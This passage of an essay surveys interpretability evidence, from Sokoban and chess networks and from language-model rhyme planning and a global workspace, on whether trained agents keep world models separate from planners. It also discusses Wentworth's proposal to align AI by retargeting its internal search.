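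To test this classification, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The difference in group size explains only part of this gap, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

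They also edited the channels at 10,000 points during play to make the player take a different action. The scores measure how often this worked and are shown next to the best scores from the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over all squares | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
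| Player paths | 53.2% |
| Box moves, through a probe | 82.5% |
| Player moves, through a probe | 20.7% |

The player's paths score lower because they affect the next action only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

### How a path grows

Suppose a box has to travel along one row. Let a(x) be the number on square x in the channel for "push right". Leaving out the network's gates and the other directions, one update looks roughly like this:

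new a(x) = a(x) + w · a(x − 1) + w · a(x + 1) + e(x)

The weight w is positive, and e(x) is the current observation's contribution, which is positive where a path should start and negative at obstacles. The term with a(x − 1) extends a path forwards, because a box pushed right from square x − 1 lands on x, where it may get another push. The term with a(x + 1) extends a path backwards from a push that has to happen later.

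If the box is on square 1 and the target is on square 6, the observation first activates square 1 for the first push and square 5 for the last push. One update activates squares 2 and 4, and another activates square 3, which completes the path. A path that grew only from the box would need four updates. The same rule would extend the path past the target, but negative signals from the target and the observation cancel this.

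Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn. These kernels have smaller weights than the ones for straight lines, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

A box can leave a square in only one direction at a time, so the network also has to choose one. On each square, the short-term channels for different directions subtract from one another, and the strongest suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared at first, but one took over within two steps. When they removed the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

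### A box on its way round a wall

The kernels can also remove a path that leads nowhere. In one 20-by-20 level, the obvious route from the target back towards the box runs into a wall:

1. One path grows forwards from the box and another backwards from the target. The second reaches a junction that the box could enter from above, with pushes down, or from the left, with pushes to the right.
2. The kernels for straight lines are stronger, so the path continues upwards in the "push down" channel and suppresses "push right" at the junction.
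3. At the top it meets a wall, turns into the "push right" channel and runs into a second wall.
4. The activation at the second wall is strongly negative. The kernels that normally extend a path now carry this negative value back along it, towards the junction.
5. "Push down" weakens at the junction and "push right" takes over. A new path grows from there and joins the one from the box.

When Taufeeque and colleagues made the number at the second wall positive, the network failed to backtrack and drew a route through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had faded next to a square with a negative number. Making that number positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where the network also uses negative numbers to choose between directions.

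### The rules inside the search

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the extension kernels as part of a learned transition model, because they encode how each move changes a position. Their findings suggest that this model isn't separate from the planner, though they don't ask that question themselves. In the simplified formula, the same kernel entry encodes the effect of a move and extends the plan. The difference between x − 1 and x represents the fact that a push to the right moves a box by one square, and adding w · a(x − 1) extends the plan.

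MuZero's search can query its dynamics network for the result of an action and then use that result in any way. The Sokoban network has no such interface, because applying the rule for a push already extends a path. If the game changed so that each push moved a box two squares, the extension kernels would have to change, which would also change the search. At least this part of the model is entangled with planning in the way Flint described.

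The plan, however, has its own representation, which researchers can read and edit. So the network has a visible internal boundary between the plan and the process that builds it. Flint's entangled agent also keeps a plan in memory but no fitted model. Unlike that agent, the Sokoban network doesn't have to infer how the world works, because training has fixed the rules in its weights.

One experiment complicates this reading. The network failed on large levels because its paths faded with distance. Multiplying a set of its recurrent kernels by 1.2 let the paths grow further, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 version of the level with the two walls. This change affects how strongly the search spreads but not where a push lands. One could therefore assign the position of a large weight in the kernel to the world model and its size to the planner, but the two would still not be separate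 modules, because position and size are properties of the same weights.

The rule that boxes can't enter walls is less entangled, because it comes from the negative signals and not from the extension kernels alone. Part of the objective, by contrast, is mixed in with the search. The player receives a small penalty for each step, but the path channels don't record how long a path is. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first. When Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two half-built routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one.

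### How far the case reaches

Taufeeque and colleagues have only partly explained the network. They can't explain what makes it switch from one box to another and back, or why moving the player one square sometimes changes the plan. The network may also contain knowledge of the rules in places they haven't found.

The basic design seems to recur across training runs. An automatic search of four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, found between 28 and 36 channels for planned moves and next actions, with similar extension kernels. Most of the networks also showed the full pattern of competition between directions. But all five networks share an architecture that applies the same local operation to every square. Sokoban's rules are also local and the same everywhere, so a kernel that shifts a number by one square fits them almost perfectly. A network with a different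 architecture might learn a different design.

The training also did not favor separating the world model from planning. The walls changed from level to level, but the rules and the goal of putting boxes on targets stayed the same. If a push sometimes moved a box one square and sometimes two, an agent might benefit from storing that rule separately. Nobody has tested this with the Sokoban network.

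No one has shown that the network is the most efficient of its size either, and there are signs that it isn't. When Taufeeque and colleagues fixed its forget gates, which control how much of the old memory it keeps, at their average values, the solve rate fell by only 2.7%. A network that uses less computation might therefore do nearly as well. Guez and colleagues also trained a version with nine different layers that each run once per move. It solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for the version that runs three layers three times. Both apply nine layers per move, but the version with nine different layers has to store more weights.

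That larger network also gives the closest thing to a direct comparison with a separated agent. It solved 80% of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes. A tree search that used a small DRC network to suggest moves solved 94%, but took ten hours, more than 12 times as long. A tree search works out the result of each move before going on, so its model of the game is separate from the search. The network was much faster, but it solved fewer levels, and Flint's question is about agents that perform equally well.

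### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Unlike the Sokoban network, it learned from games in which a tree search had chosen the moves, so it may have learned to imitate part of that search.

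Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the solver's second. They replaced the activations on the square where the third move would end with activations from a slightly altered position. This typically lowered the probability of the right first move from, say, 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations on other squares had a much smaller effect, except on the altered square and the square where the first move ends. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

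A boundary between rules and look-ahead is easier to look for in chess than in Sokoban, because the chess network passes information between squares through 360 *attention heads*, which researchers can examine one by one. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that link squares a bishop's move apart and 29 that link squares a rook's move apart. A different head, in the twelfth layer, often carries information from the square where the third move ends to the square where the first move ends. Some knowledge of how pieces move is therefore in different heads from at least one part of the look-ahead.

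But the piece-movement heads also take part in the look-ahead. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's square, the right move became much less likely in 60% of the puzzles they tested. These heads seem to compute what the piece could do after it arrived, which means they apply the rules as part of the look-ahead. The network's input also includes which squares some piece can reach from each square, so the network didn't have to learn all of the movement rules itself.

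Later studies make a single look-ahead module seem less likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that the network looks ahead as far as the seventh move and can consider several lines of play, but that different heads matter in different types of puzzle. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's layers into simpler parts and found that it reasons in parallel, which fits the way it scores all moves at once. Neither study reports a store of rules that the look-ahead uses. The clearest test would be to edit only the piece-movement heads to change how one piece moves, then check whether the network looks ahead correctly under the new rule.

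The look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network had the right move at a middle layer but its final output was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers shifted the choice towards safer play, often replacing a sacrifice with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safer play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. So if researchers find a planner in such a network, they will also have to check whether later layers override it.

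## Changing a trained system's goal by editing its planner's input

If researchers could find a planner inside a trained network and show that later layers don't override it, they might be able to change what the network pursues. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) and called it "Just Retarget the Search". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks, and alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend.

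He makes two assumptions. One is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different systems learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. The AI would then have a concept close to the one its designers have in mind. The other is that training produces a general-purpose search that accepts a goal as input. The method has three steps:

1. Find the system's own concept for the intended goal, such as what the user wants.
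2. Find the search process.
3. Set the search's goal input to that concept.

Suppose training has given the grid robot a map and a planner whose goal is the charger. An engineer finds the map's representation of the workshop and copies it into the planner's goal input. The robot now heads for the workshop, although nobody has retrained it or told it what a workshop looks like.

Wentworth thinks engineers would probably have to compose the goal from the system's concepts instead of finding it ready-made. He also expects that they would have to repeat the edit during training, while the search was still forming. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

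The method is attractive because writing the goal in by hand would completely solve inner alignment, the problem of making sure that the trained system pursues the chosen goal. Only outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal, would remain.

### What the method needs

The edit works only if several things are true of the system's structure:

- The planner takes its goal as an input, and its shortcuts don't depend on the old goal.
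- Engineers can find that input and overwrite it.
- The world model contains a concept for the new goal, in a form the planner can use.
- The planner's results determine what the system does.

If the planner calls itself, engineers also have to choose which calls to edit. To plan a route to the workshop, the robot might first plan a route to the lift. If an engineer set "workshop" as the goal of every call, the call for the lift would become another call for the workshop, and the planner would never finish. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth therefore says that only the "outermost call" should change.

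These conditions are close to the strongest of the three senses of separation, in which the world model and the planner are modules. A system that only stores a map might not meet these conditions.

### Understanding only the world model

Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 that engineers would need to understand only the system's world model, while its planner and goals could stay opaque. They would find useful concepts in the world model, define a goal in terms of them, and train or build a different agent to pursue that goal. This requires a distinct, readable representation of the world but not a retargetable planner, because the engineers would make a new one.

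Ruthenis expects the world model to be the easiest part to read. Many other parts of the system have to use it, so it should store facts in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could read the whole model. Heuristics need only consistent inputs and outputs, so each one might work differently inside.

One can also argue that a capable system will have one world model instead of many small ones. For example, an AI might play chess against someone while debating them. The debate may distract the opponent, and the opponent's style of play may reveal how they think. A system with separate models for chess and debate would miss these connections.

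Ruthenis concedes that language models don't seem to work this way. Researchers can use a technique called ROME to edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then answers prompts about the tower in ways that fit the edit, but it doesn't mention the tower when prompted about Rome. It would be expected to if it kept all its facts about Rome in one place.

Commenters also objected that a world model can divide up the same world in several ways, for example by grouping people by job or by ethnicity. It may then contain several concepts that roughly match a human one, and the system's training may determine which concepts it has. Another commenter pointed out that two agents with the same concepts but different purposes would behave very differently. Ruthenis replied that the proposal allows for this, because it uses the world model as a foundation for a different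 agent.

### What engineers could do with each kind of agent

If an agent has distinct modules, engineers can read and edit its world model and its goal separately. The grid robot with a map and a search procedure is a simple example. When someone bricks up a doorway, an engineer can update the map by changing one of its 180 bits. To send the robot to the workshop instead of the charger, the engineer can rewrite the seven bits that specify the goal.

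Researchers can read the Sokoban network's path channels and redirect a box by editing them, but its planner is too entangled for them to cleanly swap its goal. To make the network put more weight on saving steps, for example, they would have to retrain it or redesign the kernels that build its paths, because nobody has found a number inside it that sets the penalty for each step.

When an agent's world model and planner are entangled, engineers have to rely on its behaviour. The corridor robot with a high penalty for moving and the one with a noisy sensor follow the same merged rule, so an engineer who sees only the rule can't tell which goal the robot has or how the rule should change if the penalty changes. If an agent accepts many goals, engineers may still be able to infer how its world works from its choices, but they would have to retrain it to give it a new kind of goal.

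### Rhymes chosen in advance

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models. Each layer of these models updates a list of activations for every token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They used it to trace how features promote one another, then tested their conclusions by intervening in the original model.

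In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They could also make the line end with "green", but only by intervening at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word they injected in 70% of cases.

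They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The result shows that the model can store an intended output in a form researchers can overwrite. This is like the second sense of separation, except that the distinct representation is of a plan, not the world. We can't tell from this result whether the model's knowledge of rabbits is separate from the process that chose the word.

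Results for other models are weaker. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced activations to see which ones mattered, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. For the other models, the results support only the weakest kind of claim, that the information can be recovered.

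*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter test, counting a model as planning only if one representation causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" comes next. In couplets, even large models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead. *What's the plan?* is more positive, reporting that steering can change the rhyme or the answer to a question across the models it covers.

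### Maps that the agent doesn't follow

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looked for a world model in GPT-OSS-20B by training probes to reconstruct an 11-by-11 grid from the model's activations. The probes were more accurate at layer 15 than at layer 7 or layer 23. Accuracy is probably lower at layer 23 because later layers turn the map into whatever the model needs to produce its next token.

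The maps can have large gaps. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) studied language models trained on sequences of valid actions in puzzles such as Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle. Probes could read most facts about the puzzle's state, but did poorly at identifying which block was on top of which, a fact that any planner for this puzzle needs. Both studies support the weakest sense of separation, though the second does so only partly.

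*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and instructions. In one model, it labelled neurons by the words their weights were associated with. Between the first layer and layer 17, the share linked to verbs of motion rose from 25.8% to 40.3%, and the share linked to objects fell from 22.3% to 17.7%. The processing thus shifts gradually from perception to action within a single pathway. Separate modules would more likely produce a boundary between layers, although the two kinds of neurons could also belong to separate modules within the same layer.

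The most direct warning for anyone who wants to edit a goal comes from *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Three language models had to find their way through 5-by-5 grids while seeing only the neighbouring cells. The models often went back and forth between the same cells, even though one probe could read the known part of the map very accurately and another could rank the available moves by how far from the goal each would leave the model.

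In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In about 40% of comparisons in a simulated online shop, the probe chose the better of two products and the model chose the worse one. Some of this gap may exist because Luo and colleagues trained the probe, but not the model, on the right answers.

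They then tried to change the models' choices. Pushing the activations in the direction that the probe read had small and inconsistent effects. They got better results by measuring how activations naturally change when the values of actions differ and reproducing that change, especially in later layers. This method raised one model's average reward in the online shop from 0.358 to 0.452. So researchers can recover information about the value of actions, but the place where they read it isn't necessarily an input to whatever chooses the action. An engineer who found a readable goal might write a new one there and see little change in behaviour.

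### A workspace that many processes read

The best evidence for a distinct representation comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, even if it never does. For each layer ℓ they computed

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ ]

Here h_ℓ is the activations at that layer, and h_final is the last layer's activations at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ affects h_final, and the average covers 1,000 texts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the table the model uses to turn final activations into word scores gives a direction in layer ℓ's activations for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point.

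Gurnee and colleagues then swapped one concept for another. When a Claude model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps made the answer that fitted the new concept the top-ranked one in 54% to 70% of cases, depending on the model.

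One swap can also affect several operations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and poorly for small numbers.

The swaps had no effect on some tasks. In one experiment the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French":

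| Task | Normal response | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | continues in Spanish | continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after a French sentence is added | yes | yes |

The results for the other passages, eight in all, were similar. The model must therefore also represent the language in some other form, which it uses for routine processing. The shared representations account for at most about 10% of the variation in activations. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness.

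This supports the second sense of separation, because the model stores distinct representations that many of its processes use. It doesn't support the third, because the workspace holds facts such as "spider" as well as planned rhymes and choices of strategy, such as whether to repeat an earlier choice or switch. All of these share one format, so the workspace doesn't separate a world model from a planner. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the processing consists of clearly encapsulated modules.

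One of their experiments comes close to writing in a goal. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and concepts such as "honest" appeared in the workspace. Removing those concepts largely undid the improvement. But they put the concepts there by training, whereas Wentworth wants to set the goal directly.

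A goal written into the workspace might also leave the model's routine behaviour unchanged. Wentworth describes something similar in people. He thinks engineers with the right tools could retarget an adult's search process, since people already take on all sorts of jobs, but he adds that most people act on habit most of the time.

### Heuristics, copies and goals inside the map

A system might do most of its planning before it begins anything resembling a search. One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* expects future systems to generate perhaps ten plans and pick the best, with most of the work going into generating them. *Searching for Search* (2022) counts a process that finds one solution among 2^N candidates as doing N bits of optimisation. If only one plan in a billion is good enough, finding it takes about 30 bits. Choosing the best of ten plans contributes 3.3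 bits, so the heuristics that proposed them contribute the other 27 or so.

An engineer who changed the goal only for the final choice of route would change the robot's behaviour very little. If all ten candidate routes led towards the charger, a robot whose new goal was the workshop would still head towards the charger, on the route that passed closest to the workshop.

Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for winning. If someone retargeted it to own as many pawns as possible, those heuristics and its table of solved endgames would no longer help. Wentworth's view that such shortcuts rarely depend on the goal is plausible for finding a way around a building, but less so for Stockfish. The commenter who expects ten plans concedes that retargeting might work on a system that calls a general search on its subproblems, but still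 expects real systems to be more specialised.

A planner may also be spread across several parts of a network. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, information can't return to an earlier layer during a pass. *Searching for Search* points out that a transformer that needs the same subroutine five times in one pass therefore has to learn it in five places. An engineer who edited the goal input to one copy would leave the other four unchanged, unless all five took their goal from a shared representation.

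Conversely, one part may serve several purposes. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The model uses it both in ordinary sums and to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Editing such a part for one purpose could disturb its other uses.

The goal may even be part of the world model. Suppose the robot's map stores a value for each room, highest next to the charger and lower further away. The goal is then encoded in the values of all 100 rooms, and sending the robot to the workshop means recalculating every one. One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* suggests that, in systems of this general kind, engineers could find a concept in the world model, set its value by hand, and let the system work out the consequences. But early on, the system may not have learned the concept yet, and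 later it may make plans that lead to situations where the concept no longer clearly applies.

Even if engineers can write a goal into the planner's input, the system's concept of that goal may not match theirs. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) warns that a system's concepts for the things people care about could be very fuzzy. If every workshop in the robot's training had a red door, its concept of a workshop might be little more than "room with a red door". An edit using that concept would seem to work until another kind of room also had a red door.

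### Building separated agents on purpose

Developers could deliberately build agents with separate world models and planners, as the essay *Decomposing Agency* proposes, instead of searching trained systems for these modules. Some of the parts already exist. *Agentic World Modeling* counts forecasting simulators and video models as world models without planners. If a developer adds a planner with an explicit goal input to one of these, nobody has to search for the goal afterwards.

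A commenter on Ruthenis's argument describes a stricter version. Developers would first use AI tools to help people build a world model that those people understand. They would then discard the tools and train a new agent entirely in simulations from that model, with no direct access to data. The agent could learn about the world only through a model that people had checked, but it would not learn about anything the model left out.

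Developers lose little efficiency by insisting on separation if it is the efficient design. Otherwise, the loss depends on how often the agent has to plan. One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* expects the efficiency gap for advanced systems to be much larger than a factor of ten, and compares it to the gap between an older machine-learning method and modern deep learning. Separated agents would then lose to specialised ones even under moderate competition. Another commenter expects less competition and thinks agents with edited goals could be good enough despite being inefficient.

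Developers might avoid part of the disadvantage by keeping a separated agent as a master copy and compiling a merged version for everyday use, as the robot does when it moves to a new building and merges its planner with its map. To change the goal, they would edit the master copy and compile it again. This is safe for the robot because the merged program makes exactly the moves that the search would have chosen. A neural network trained to imitate a separated agent would not be guaranteed to act as that agent would, so developers would still have to check that the network pursued the goal in the master copy.
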